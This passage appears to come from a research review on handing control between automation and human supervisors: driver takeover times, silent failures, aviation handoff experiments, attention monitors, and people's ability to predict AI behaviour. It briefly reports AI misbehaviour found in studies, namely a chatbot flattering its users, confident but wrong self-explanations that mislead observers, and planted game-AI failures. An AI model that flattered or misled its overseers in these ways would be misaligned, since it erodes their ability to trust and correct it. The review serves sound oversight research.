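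Suppose the officer follows the confidence display imperfectly, personally deciding one in ten of the confident contacts and accepting half of the doubtful labels. The team's accuracy falls to 90.4 per cent, losing almost all of the gain from accurate confidence. If the officer follows the display perfectly but is right on only 60 per cent of the doubtful contacts, because those are hard for people too, the team is right 89.6 per cent of the time, slightly less than the aircraft alone. An officer with the civil flight schedule might be right about 95 per cent of the doubtful contacts, which would raise the team's accuracy to 96.6 per cent. In this example, the schedule adds 3 percentage points, slightly less than the 3.6 that the confidence display adds. The schedule is worth consulting in the minute available only if the display shows which contacts to look up.

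## Experiments on passing control between machine and person

A display that marks a label as doubtful shows the watch officer where to look, but the officer still has to take over the decision before time runs out. The takeover rule accounts for this with *t*, the chance that the officer finishes in time. Most measurements of how long people need to take over come from driving simulators, in which software steers until the driver takes control.

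### The stages of a takeover

Suppose a driver is watching a film when the car approaches roadworks that it cannot handle. The driver first has to notice that something is wrong, either from an alarm or the way the car is moving. The driver then looks at the road and works out that the left lane is closed and a lorry is alongside. Next, the driver decides what to do, such as braking instead of changing lanes, and does it. Finally, the driver corrects that first movement and gets the car back under steady control.

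The stages of taking over overlap, and drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they understand the scene. Feng (2026) points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that looking, understanding, intending to step in and being able to control the car develop at different rates. The first touch of a pedal is therefore an incomplete measure of readiness.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input. This excludes the time the driver then needs to settle into control. Researchers usually detect the first input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 per cent of its travel. The reviewers don't count the return of hands to the wheel, because that movement is largely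 a reflex and takes about the same time in different situations.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers on ordinary roads from cars with driver assistance. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of those, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, so a measurement that ended at the switch-off would miss the riskiest moment. Many drivers probably took over because the gap was closing, and braking takes time to work, so these results don't show that the takeovers caused the danger.

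### Measured times and their spread

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology with a typical design. A simulated car drives itself at 100 km/h while the participant does a memory task. At a random moment 30 to 60 seconds into the drive, the car signals the participant to take over because there is a collision ahead. The participant is then seven seconds, or about 194 metres, from the collision.

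Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 published cases in which takeover took 2.72 seconds on average, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some results in their review show that takeover time depends heavily on the conditions.

| Drivers and conditions | Average (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed ages, watching video, urgent, request by light and vibration | 1.88 | 0.80 |
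| Young, no other task, urgent, light traffic | 2.58 | 0.97 |
| Young, no other task, urgent, heavy traffic | 3.52 | 1.17 |
| Young, reading, not urgent | 3.61 | 1.79 |
| Older, reading, not urgent | 4.33 | 1.84 |

Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. The older readers averaged 4.3 seconds, but if their times followed a lognormal curve, as such data often do, about 8 per cent of those drivers would need more than seven seconds. Some would hurry if they had less time. One experiment that Wang and Zhou cite recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-urgent takeovers.

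Takeover times have been shorter in real cars. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, each manufacturer's average was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. The people in those cars were probably test drivers watching for trouble, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly someone reading a book would take over.

Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds of warning before they must take over, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this leaves drivers with a poor grasp of the situation. They suggest adding a buffer to each driver's predicted takeover time. From the time budgets that earlier studies recommended, they calculate an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

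That buffer is uncertain because eight of the 11 studies in the comparison of time budgets recommended the longest warning they had tested or an even longer one. The average therefore depends partly on which warnings the researchers tested. Drivers who get a very long warning and see nothing wrong may also take it for a false alarm. Drivers also use up some of any extra time. In one study, increasing the warning from five to seven seconds raised the average takeover time from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds, so drivers gained only about 1.2 of the two extra seconds.

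These figures don't give a value of *t* for the watch officer, who interprets a radar track instead of a road. They do suggest that a navy should time the slowest officers in its drills as well as the average one, and keep timing until the officer has caught up with the other contacts.

### When no request comes

A handover request covers the first stage by alerting the person. In a silent failure, the person has to notice the problem unaided. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) simulated a silent failure in which a car overtook along a path that crossed a motorcyclist's, as if the software had not detected the rider. The car would hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervened.

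Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured responses to steering failures of different severity. A simulated car followed a bend by itself until the software added a constant error to its steering, with no alarm. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. If the car would have left the road *F* seconds after the failure began, the average time remaining at takeover was about

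0.33 + 0.36*F* seconds.

Drivers took about 1.6 seconds to respond to a failure that would take the car off the road in three seconds, which left them 1.4 seconds. When they had six seconds, they took about 3.5 to respond, which left 2.5. They used almost two-thirds of each additional second before responding, perhaps because a slow drift takes longer to recognise.

The standard deviation of the remaining time was about 30 per cent of its average. Of this spread, 61 per cent came from the same driver responding differently to similar failures, and 35 per cent came from differences between drivers. Selecting quick drivers would therefore leave most of the spread. When drivers also had to listen for target letters, their remaining time fell by about 0.1 seconds and their steering corrections were about 12 per cent weaker.

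Drivers left the road in only 0.25 per cent of trials, but conditions were close to ideal because every 15-second trial contained a steering error and the drivers' main job was to watch for it. Mole and colleagues used their results to simulate plausible failures on real roads, and predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes.

Drivers did worse in a more varied test. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers through six silent failures each on a simulated city route, with hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. In 32 of the 218 events they report, about 15 per cent, the driver never took over. Lead time averaged 1.1 seconds (standard deviation 1.0). It was about 1.1 seconds longer for visible hazards than for hidden ones, and 0.6 seconds shorter at night than by day. The drivers had all practised one silent failure beforehand, so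 they knew such failures could happen.

The experiment also tested whether a display could reveal a failure that the car had not detected. One group saw boxes around the objects the car had recognised, another saw its planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Drivers could spot a failure if a pedestrian had no box or if the planned path ran through a pedestrian. The boxes alone raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale compared with no display. Adding the path removed most of that gain. The planned path, alone or with the boxes, raised trust instead.

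More trust is of doubtful benefit when a car fails six times in one drive. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, although drivers with better awareness succeeded more often. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. For the watch officer, the equivalent of the boxes would be a list of the evidence the aircraft has used, which might help the officer notice that a flight plan is missing.

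### Watching and doing

People who supervise a machine often notice problems later than people doing the task themselves, and take longer to recover. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Mole and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers whose automatic cruise control failed silently were slower to brake than drivers who had been controlling their own speed.

*A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) gives three main causes. Attention fades when nothing happens for long, and people who trust a machine look at it less. Automation also removes feedback, such as the pull of a steering wheel on a bend. Finally, people process information less deeply when they receive it passively than when they have to act on it. An officer who had plotted a contact's course by hand would probably remember that it turned ten minutes ago, while one who had only received the aircraft's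 label might never have known.

Endsley distinguishes deliberate losses of awareness from unintended ones. An officer who deliberately looks away to deal with other contacts still has to catch up before taking over.

Endsley concludes from this that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisors are to know what matters and be able to take over, and calls this the *automation conundrum*. Supervisors might also get little practice at taking over. Endsley reports that in 2017, Waymo's test cars in California drove an average of 5,596 miles between disengagements, occasions when the software gave up control or the driver took it. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one every 187 hours, or more than four working weeks of driving. But human drivers averaged about 490,000 miles per crash, by the same figures, so at that time the cars still needed someone ready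 to step in.

The comparison between watching and driving supports only part of the conundrum. It shows that supervision can slow people down, but not that people supervise a more reliable machine less well. Testing that would require an experiment that varies the machine's reliability. Ranes and colleagues did vary reliability, but their five-minute trials were probably too short for complacency to develop.

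A team can also improve even as its supervisor gets worse at catching errors. Suppose an aircraft makes 10 errors in 1,000 labels and its crew catches 80 per cent of them. The table compares this team with two others in which the aircraft makes fewer errors but the crew pays less attention.

| Errors per 1,000 labels | Share the crew catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 2 |
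| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.7 |

Halving the aircraft's errors makes this team slightly less safe, because the crew's attention falls faster than the error rate. Cutting the errors to a tenth makes the team safer, and would even if the crew caught none of them. The conundrum matters most for machines that are reliable enough for a crew's attention to drop but still make many errors. It also matters when the remaining errors are the most serious ones, a case this count leaves out.

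The design of a transfer of control can change how much people know afterwards, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the conundrum is a fixed law. A US Army experiment tested this effect directly.

### The US Army experiment on transparency and handoffs

A literature review by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) stressed that pilots need to see what automation is deciding and what it will do next. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) reports a later USAARL experiment on how automation should take tasks from a busy pilot and give them back. The researchers tested whether a display of the automation's decisions and next actions helps, and whether the pilot should have to agree to each transfer.

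Twenty-four Army aviators, with an average of about 2,590 flight hours, handled warning lights, radio tuning, tracking and fuel management simultaneously on a desktop simulator. The tasks were much like those in Ranes and colleagues' experiment. A program estimated the aviators' workload from the combination of tasks in progress, using a table of 192 combinations. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the program chose a task to automate, and when it fell below a lower limit, the program chose one to return to the aviator. The automation performed at about 80 per cent on three of the tasks and 85 per cent on tracking.

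With *voluntary* handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a transfer, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With *forced* handoffs, the program transferred the task and the aviator could neither refuse nor reverse it. A *transparent* display added a panel with the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a transfer, and let the aviator adjust some of the program's decisions. An *opaque* display had only the switches. Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations, in varying order.

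The researchers recorded eye movements, pupil size and heart activity, and collected ratings of workload and trust. They also froze the simulation at intervals to ask the aviators what they could see (perception), what it meant (comprehension) and what would happen next (projection). In the averages below, higher efficiency and task scores are better.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
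|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Looking time on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Vogl and colleagues combined ten measures and found a significant difference between transparent and opaque displays (*p* = 0.002), while the type of handoff made no significant difference by itself. They conclude that transparent displays raised workload, that opaque displays gave better awareness overall, and that the best arrangement was an opaque display with voluntary handoffs.

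The published averages do not clearly support the conclusion about workload. Aviators rated their workload about the same with both displays. When the researchers tested the ten measures separately, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly between displays. Both averages were better with the transparent display, but according to the written summary they were worse. The table and summary also conflict on projection, which was better with opaque displays according to the summary but much worse according to the table. Either the table or the interpretation probably has some signs reversed. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence for hiding information from a crew, though it is plausible that an extra panel takes attention.

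The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger. Comprehension was clearly higher with them under both displays, and so was the radio score. Some of the gain in comprehension may come from a question about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which would be easier for someone who had pressed the switches. Perception was slightly lower with voluntary handoffs, perhaps because considering each suggestion took attention from the screen.

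The evidence on trust comes mainly from where the aviators looked. With voluntary handoffs, they spent less time checking the fuel task while the automation was doing it, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as better-calibrated trust. Questionnaire ratings of trust did not differ significantly. The automation was 80 per cent reliable, so checking it less could equally be overreliance, and the study did not test whether the aviators missed more of its errors.

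The forced condition also combined a transfer started by the program with the lack of a veto for the aviator. An automatic transfer that the aviator could cancel might have preserved awareness just as well. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and the simulator simple, and they recommend tests in better simulators and real aircraft.

The study's main limitation for the watch officer is that the program automated a task when it estimated that the person was overloaded, whereas the officer needs to take over when the machine may be wrong. The transparent panel showed the automation's state and its reasons for switching, but not how likely it was to be right. The study therefore did not test takeover from an unsure machine. It recommends against permanent confidence readouts, but no aviator in the experiment saw one. McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment is better evidence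 on that question, and the confidence display helped there.

### Directing a pilot's attention

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested an "attention calibration system" meant to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and their other work. Participants flew in real combat manoeuvres with simulated autonomous control while doing other tasks related to the fight. Smith and Schnell recorded where participants looked, along with their task performance, workload and trust. With the system on, task performance and trust rose and workload fell.

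These results are encouraging because the flights were real and the pilots had other work to do. But the pilots may have done better on their other tasks because they watched the autonomy less, and greater trust is useful only when the autonomy is reliable. A test with planned errors could show whether the system draws the pilot's attention back to the autonomy in time.

In earlier flights, researchers tried to measure pilots' trust in autonomy as it changed, so that a cockpit could eventually respond to it. In nine live-flight scenarios, nine evaluation pilots managed a mission while an autonomous agent flew their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers tracked when pilots disengaged the autonomy, how often they checked it and how hard they were working, and compared these measures with ordinary trust questionnaires. They concluded that the measures could indicate trust in real time, but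 left for later work the question of whether a pilot trusted the autonomy too much, too little or about the right amount.

That remaining step is difficult because a pilot who rarely looks at the autonomy may trust it or may be overloaded, and one who switches it off may distrust it or may have spotted a real error. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how reliable the autonomy was at that moment, the same *q* that the crew finds hard to estimate.

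Prompting people also changes what their behaviour means. In Feng's example, a car asks its driver to look at some roadworks, and the driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The glance may show understanding or mere compliance, and the reply may express confidence in the car. A question such as "Which lane is open?" would be a better test, but answering it takes time and attention that the driver may need for the manoeuvre. An aircraft could ask the watch officer which way the contact had turned before letting the officer take over, if there were time.

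### Automated pilots and machine recommendations

Some aircraft may soon carry a mission specialist and an automated pilot, with nobody on board trained to fly. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews*, studied this arrangement in a simulated maritime surveillance mission. In one version, the automated pilot flew from point to point, and the person had to intervene to keep it from flying over enemy ships that would damage the aircraft. In the other, the automated pilot avoided the ships by itself.

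The second version used *control barrier functions*, which limit how fast a vehicle may approach a boundary. In a simple form, if *d* is the distance to the danger zone and *k* is a constant, the aircraft must satisfy

closing speed ≤ *kd*.

With *k* at 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres from the zone may approach it at up to 100 metres per second, but at 500 metres the limit is 50. The aircraft therefore has to turn further away as it gets nearer.

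Automatic avoidance reduced damage and made team performance more predictable, but missions took longer. Participants viewed the automated pilot favourably when it succeeded and adjusted their trust when it failed. The result supports removing the need for a takeover when engineers can define the danger in advance, such as an enemy ship at a known position. Automatic avoidance would not help if the software had labelled that ship as a fishing boat.

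Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, tested a machine that recommends who should hold control. Participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter on a mission to strike ground targets, refuel and avoid missiles. They flew with no assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with an AI that offered to take over altitude and heading and fly to the next goal. They could accept or reject the AI's offers.

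| Average result | No assistance | Autopilot | AI recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 13% | 8% |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness, out of 5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Participants became more alert, whereas the automation conundrum would predict that they became less engaged as the machine did more. But this was a pilot study, and Paul and colleagues report only averages, without the number of participants or any measure of spread. Participants also flew the conditions in the same order, with the AI third and sixth, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The AI could do more than the autopilot, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the recommendations themselves. The comparison did not include a failure, so it did not test whether the alert participants would catch one.

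### Who should start the transfer

A person, the machine itself or a separate monitor can start a transfer of control. Each relies on different evidence.

| Who starts it | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Noticing that something is wrong | Attention may be elsewhere |
| The machine | Its estimate of its own reliability or the person's workload | Gives no warning of a silent failure |
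| A separate monitor | A check outside the machine's own estimate | May share the machine's data, or raise false alarms |

People often start transfers without being asked. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers in Wang and Zhou's road data that involved braking or steering, drivers had begun to intervene before the assistance switched off. Because the data contain only takeovers, they cannot show how often drivers should have stepped in but did not. The simulator failures in which about 15 per cent of drivers never took over give some idea of that risk.

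A machine that recognises its limits can warn the person earlier, as a car may do before roadworks marked on its map. Its request to hand over control also reaches someone who is looking elsewhere. But it makes no request when it fails without detecting the failure, so transfers started by the machine cannot be the only protection.

A separate monitor could catch some of those errors if it used different evidence, such as a second sensor or the civil flight schedule. Some proposed monitors track the person instead. Mobility Engineering's *AI Co-Pilot Enhances Human Precision for Safer Aviation* describes a guardian program that compares where the pilot is looking with the parts of the scene that most influence the program's neural network. When the two differ, the program takes control of the aircraft.

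This could help a distracted pilot, but a difference in attention between the pilot and the autonomous system does not show which is looking at the wrong thing. During a silent failure, the pilot may be the only one looking at the hazard. *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gentler response, in which a safety barrier adjusts the aircraft's behaviour according to the operator's measured attention. In the earlier formula, this could mean lowering *k* while the operator is looking elsewhere, so that the aircraft turns away from danger sooner, giving the operator more time.

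The three sources of warning work better together than alone, provided that they fail for different reasons. If the officer noticed half of the failures that the aircraft gives no warning of, and an independent monitor caught 60 per cent, together they would catch 80 per cent (1 − 0.5 × 0.4). False alarms also add up. If the officer, the aircraft and the monitor independently flagged 3, 2 and 5 per cent of good labels by mistake, nearly 10 per cent of good labels would prompt an unnecessary transfer or check.

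Starting a transfer is also separate from approving it. The Army results support asking the person to agree when there is time, even if a machine suggests the transfer. Agreeing takes a few seconds, which may be too long if a collision is imminent. When control passes from machine to person, the machine must confirm that someone has accepted it. If nobody has, the machine needs a safe action it can carry out alone. A car can slow down, and the uncrewed aircraft could keep tracking the contact while the ship holds fire or turns away.

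## Experiments on foreseeing behaviour in untrained situations

The watch officer needs to know what the aircraft will do next, whether the officer overrules it or leaves it alone. Crews cannot learn this through practice alone because there are too many possible situations. If six conditions, such as weather, traffic and jamming, can each take four values, there are 4,096 combinations, and a crew that spent ten minutes on each would need about 680 hours to cover them all.

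The crew depends on a *mental model*, a working idea of how the machine behaves that people can apply to cases they have never seen. This model doesn't have to match how the software works. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) point out in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that people can use a refrigerator's controls without understanding how it cools.

A crew may want to predict whether the machine will succeed or what action it will take. An officer who expects the aircraft to fail at a task has a reason to take over, but can't tell from that whether it will fly home or turn towards an airliner. McDermott and colleagues' definition of predictability covers actions, since it includes the machine's future intentions, states and activities. Most experiments test only one kind of prediction, and good results in predicting success are little evidence that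 people can predict actions.

### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

An AI system's success on hard problems is often a poor guide to whether it can solve easy ones, although people tend to make that inference about colleagues. Researchers describe this uneven ability as a *jagged frontier*. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of systems that can speak dozens of languages but fail to count the letters in a common word.

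A task is hard for people when it strains their memory, eyesight or attention, but hard for a classifier when the training data contain few similar cases or the sensors cannot distinguish between the possible answers. A fast missile in heavy rain might therefore be easy for the aircraft to identify, while a fishing boat with an unusual mast might be hard, even though anyone with binoculars would recognise it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI systems also lack some processes behind human performance, such as monitoring one's own progress and correcting mistakes, so people's intuitions about how ability carries over between tasks are badly wrong.

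Experience doesn't always correct these intuitions. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be closely correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants' average predictions were considerably less accurate for an AI's choices than for other people's choices in the same decision problems.

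Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize from a language model's answer to one question to its likely performance on another. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers used these revisions to predict which questions people would give to different language models. Larger models did better on those questions when mistakes mattered little, but the largest could do worse when mistakes mattered a lot, because a few good answers made people overconfident in them.

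Those models are now old, but the same thing could happen with a better machine. Suppose one classifier correctly labels only airliners, and the officer relies on it only for airliners. A second also labels missiles correctly but fails on patrol aircraft. The officer sees it label missiles correctly, assumes patrol aircraft are easier, and starts accepting its labels for them too. The second classifier is at least as good on every contact, but the officer accepts more wrong labels.

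### Showing selected examples

Designers can summarise a machine's behaviour by showing people a small set of situations and what it did in each. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such a summary lets people predict actions in new situations. Each of the 147 participants worked with one of two simulated agents. One moved across a grid of coloured tiles with different values, and the other chose drug treatments based on six blood measurements. After studying a summary, each participant predicted the agent's actions in nine situations that the summary did not include.

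Participants predicted correctly 37 to 38 per cent of the time on the grid, where guessing would give 20 per cent. On the drug task they were right 33 to 45 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This is far too unreliable for a crew, but the participants were online workers who saw only 12 or 24 examples, and a crew could study many more.

Accuracy varied widely with how people reasoned. Some copied the agent's action from the most similar example, while others inferred its goal and worked out which action would serve it. On the grid, the 20 participants who described inferring a goal were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the 11 who described copying. Lage and colleagues did not assign people to these strategies, so those who inferred a goal may have understood the task better. On the drug task most people copied, and they did better with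 a summary designed for copying (45 per cent) than with one designed to reveal the goal (33 per cent).

Summaries of how several machines behave also have to show how their actions fit together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with a summary of how the agents coordinated, and 3.1 with separate diagrams of each agent's most likely sequence of tasks. The separate diagrams could mislead people because the agents' individually most likely sequences might not be the ones they would carry out together.

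### Showing the states in which the choice matters most

On an empty stretch of sea, a slight turn to the left or right makes little difference, but near an airliner it could cause a collision. A *critical state* is a situation in which the machine's choice of action matters a great deal. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the machine's estimate of how well things will go after it takes action *a* in situation *s*, the situation is critical when

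highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average *Q*(*s*, *a*) > a chosen threshold.

If three possible turns score 80, 79 and 78, the gap between the best score and the average is 1. If they score 80, 15 and 10, the gap is 45, and the situation belongs in the summary.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues tested this in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), using 60 people and two programs that steered a simulated car on a motorway. The programs crashed about equally often, but one failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. A third of the people saw ten critical states for each program, a third saw random states, and a third watched each program drive for a minute. They all then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only those who had seen the critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take control from the worse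 program.

This is good evidence that critical states can help people decide when to intervene. Huang and colleagues didn't ask participants to predict how the car would steer, so the study doesn't show whether they could.

The method has a weakness in untrained situations, because the machine's own estimates determine which states are critical. If the aircraft has not learned that a closed airspace boundary matters, the summary will omit it, and the crew has to notice the omission. In an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, 72 people judged programs that played the video game Pong. Seeing a wrong action sharply reduced their trust, but a missing critical state produced only a weak tendency to take control more often. Almost half of those who had seen only correct behaviour still wanted to take control in a critical situation.

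### Letting people probe the machine

A simulator lets a crew change one condition at a time and watch what the machine does. The closest large experiment to this is by Popowski and colleagues, although the researchers, not the participants, chose the cases. The 1,250 participants tried to predict how 25 programs would rank social media posts. Each participant saw posts that one program had ranked, practised predicting its choices with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher.

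Participants predicted a program's behaviour correctly 85 per cent of the time when it met three conditions: it used a concept that came readily to mind, the concept formed a single idea, and the program applied it as the participant would. When the program failed at least one condition, they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A program did not have to be simple to be predictable. People could predict a neural network that ranked posts by how toxic they were, but not a simple program that counted words such as "I" and "we", because few people thought of that rule. A crew might likewise find it easy to predict an aircraft that "keeps away from airliners", even if its software is complicated.

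Agents built on language models are harder to probe because their behaviour varies between runs. When Rabanser and colleagues repeated each task, the agents usually chose similar types of action but varied the order. If an aircraft turns left in 60 per cent of identical runs, even a perfect observer can predict its turn only 60 per cent of the time, and a crew that ran the simulation once would not know that its behaviour varied. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), users of commercial agents had to rely on trial and error to learn what the agents could do. Their understanding remained incomplete and tied to particular tasks, and some misunderstood when and why they had to take over.

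A crew can also ask such a machine to explain itself, which is quicker than a simulation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, an older language model, would answer yes-or-no questions. Participants saw its answer to one question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without its explanation and then with it.

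| How the question changed | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| A word replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Rewritten by language models (three sets) | 46–58% | 47–58% |
| All questions | 61% | 63% |

The overall gain of two percentage points could easily be due to chance, but participants' average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. They did worst when the new question reversed an assumption of the old one, scoring below random guessing with or without the explanation. Of these changes, this reversal is the closest to an untrained situation.

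Other experiments also found mixed results on whether explanations help observers predict a model's behaviour. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries, but left much room for improvement for medical suggestions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested other AI models as observers. Ordinary explanations did not help them. Explanations from specially trained models helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. An officer should therefore use the simulator to check an aircraft's account of what it would do.

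### Telling people the rules of the machine's errors

A crew could also learn a machine's known errors as a list of rules. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes an experiment with a battle game in which researchers planted failures in the AI. Under one rule, if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, the AI's units stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. Participants who understood such a rule were better at choosing when to use the AI, and could keep it working by luring enemies out of the bottom left.

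With that rule, the officer can predict both when the AI will fail and what it will do instead. Many error rules cover only when it will fail. An officer told only that the AI is "unreliable over the strait" would know to check its labels there, but not which wrong label to expect.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people who received descriptions of an AI's common errors made more accurate decisions in two tasks, judging reviews and identifying birds. Part of the gain came from correcting those errors, and part came from relying more on the AI in cases that no description covered. This extra reliance is sensible if the descriptions cover nearly all of the AI's errors, but it could be dangerous in an untrained situation, because the crew may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the machine is reliable. In another task, people were already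 about 90 per cent accurate, and a much less accurate AI could do little to improve their decisions.

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) reports that only about half of the participants who practised on specially chosen examples correctly identified where the AI made errors, and that those who did made better decisions. Giving people written rules may help, and *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) presents a way to generate them automatically in plain language.

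Knowing a machine's errors helps people predict its behaviour more than knowing its instructions does. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people predicted a chatbot's traits from the instructions they had written for it. They tended to overestimate its good traits and underestimated how much it would flatter its users. A crew that has written an aircraft's mission orders may be similarly optimistic about how the aircraft will carry them out.

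### Using the record from similar situations

A machine's past results provide an estimate of its reliability that doesn't depend on its self-assessment. Taylor's fighter display was to show an estimate of this kind, the chance of winning. It would help the pilot predict success but would not show which way the aircraft was about to turn. Taylor also found that different dogfighting programs did not produce equivalent data, which makes it harder to use one estimator for all of them.

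The main difficulty is deciding which past situations count as similar. Suppose an aircraft has flown 20 patrols near closed airspace and stayed outside it on 18. Its estimated chance of success is 90 per cent, but with so few flights the true figure could plausibly be from 70 to 97 per cent. Counting 1,000 patrols of every kind, with the same success rate, would narrow the range to about 88 to 92 per cent, but most of those flights might not have involved closed airspace. In a truly new situation, the crew may have only the broad record.

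People may also give a good record too little weight. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which paid them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Someone who thought the tool had probability *p* of success and cared only about average winnings should bid 50*p* cents.

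| Failures in ten attempts | Bid if the record continued | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

The average bid fell by 6 cents across the three groups, although the records alone would justify a fall of 20 cents. The gap overstates how much people ignored the records, because participants had to write their own requests to the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so. They may also have disliked the risk of losing money.

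Anthis and colleagues also compared failures on easy diagrams with failures on hard ones. They expected the easy failures to put people off more, as earlier research suggested, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, which was not a significant difference. They suggest that an odd pattern of errors may not bother users who can see it clearly. If so, crews may still be able to use an aircraft that fails at easy tasks, provided its failures are regular enough to learn.

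### A patrol area with one corner closed

Suppose a crew has watched an aircraft patrol many rectangular areas by flying around their edges. Today's area is 10 kilometres by 6 kilometres, and air traffic controllers have closed a square measuring 2 kilometres on each side at the north-east corner. The aircraft is at the north-west corner, about to fly east. The crew can imagine at least three paths it might take.

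- If the aircraft repeats its usual movements, it will fly into the closed square.
- If its aim is to stay as close as possible to the boundary, it will go around the closed square and reach the south-east corner after 16 kilometres.
- If its aim is to visit the corners that are still open by the shortest route, it will cut straight across the area to the south-east corner, a distance of about 11.7 kilometres.

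All three ideas fit every patrol the crew has seen. The crew could not tell them apart by watching another hundred patrols of rectangular areas, but a patrol of an area with a curved edge might help, because an aircraft that only visits corners would cut across the curve.

| Method | What the crew could learn | What it might still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Selected examples | The aircraft flies around the edges of rectangles | Which aim explains this |
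| Critical states | Whether the aircraft treats a closed boundary as important, and how it turns there | What it does at a corner, if the examples show only straight boundaries |
| Probing in simulation | The path it takes around this corner | Whether it will do the same in the air |
| Rules of known errors | That it ignores closures announced after take-off, for example | Its path when no rule applies |
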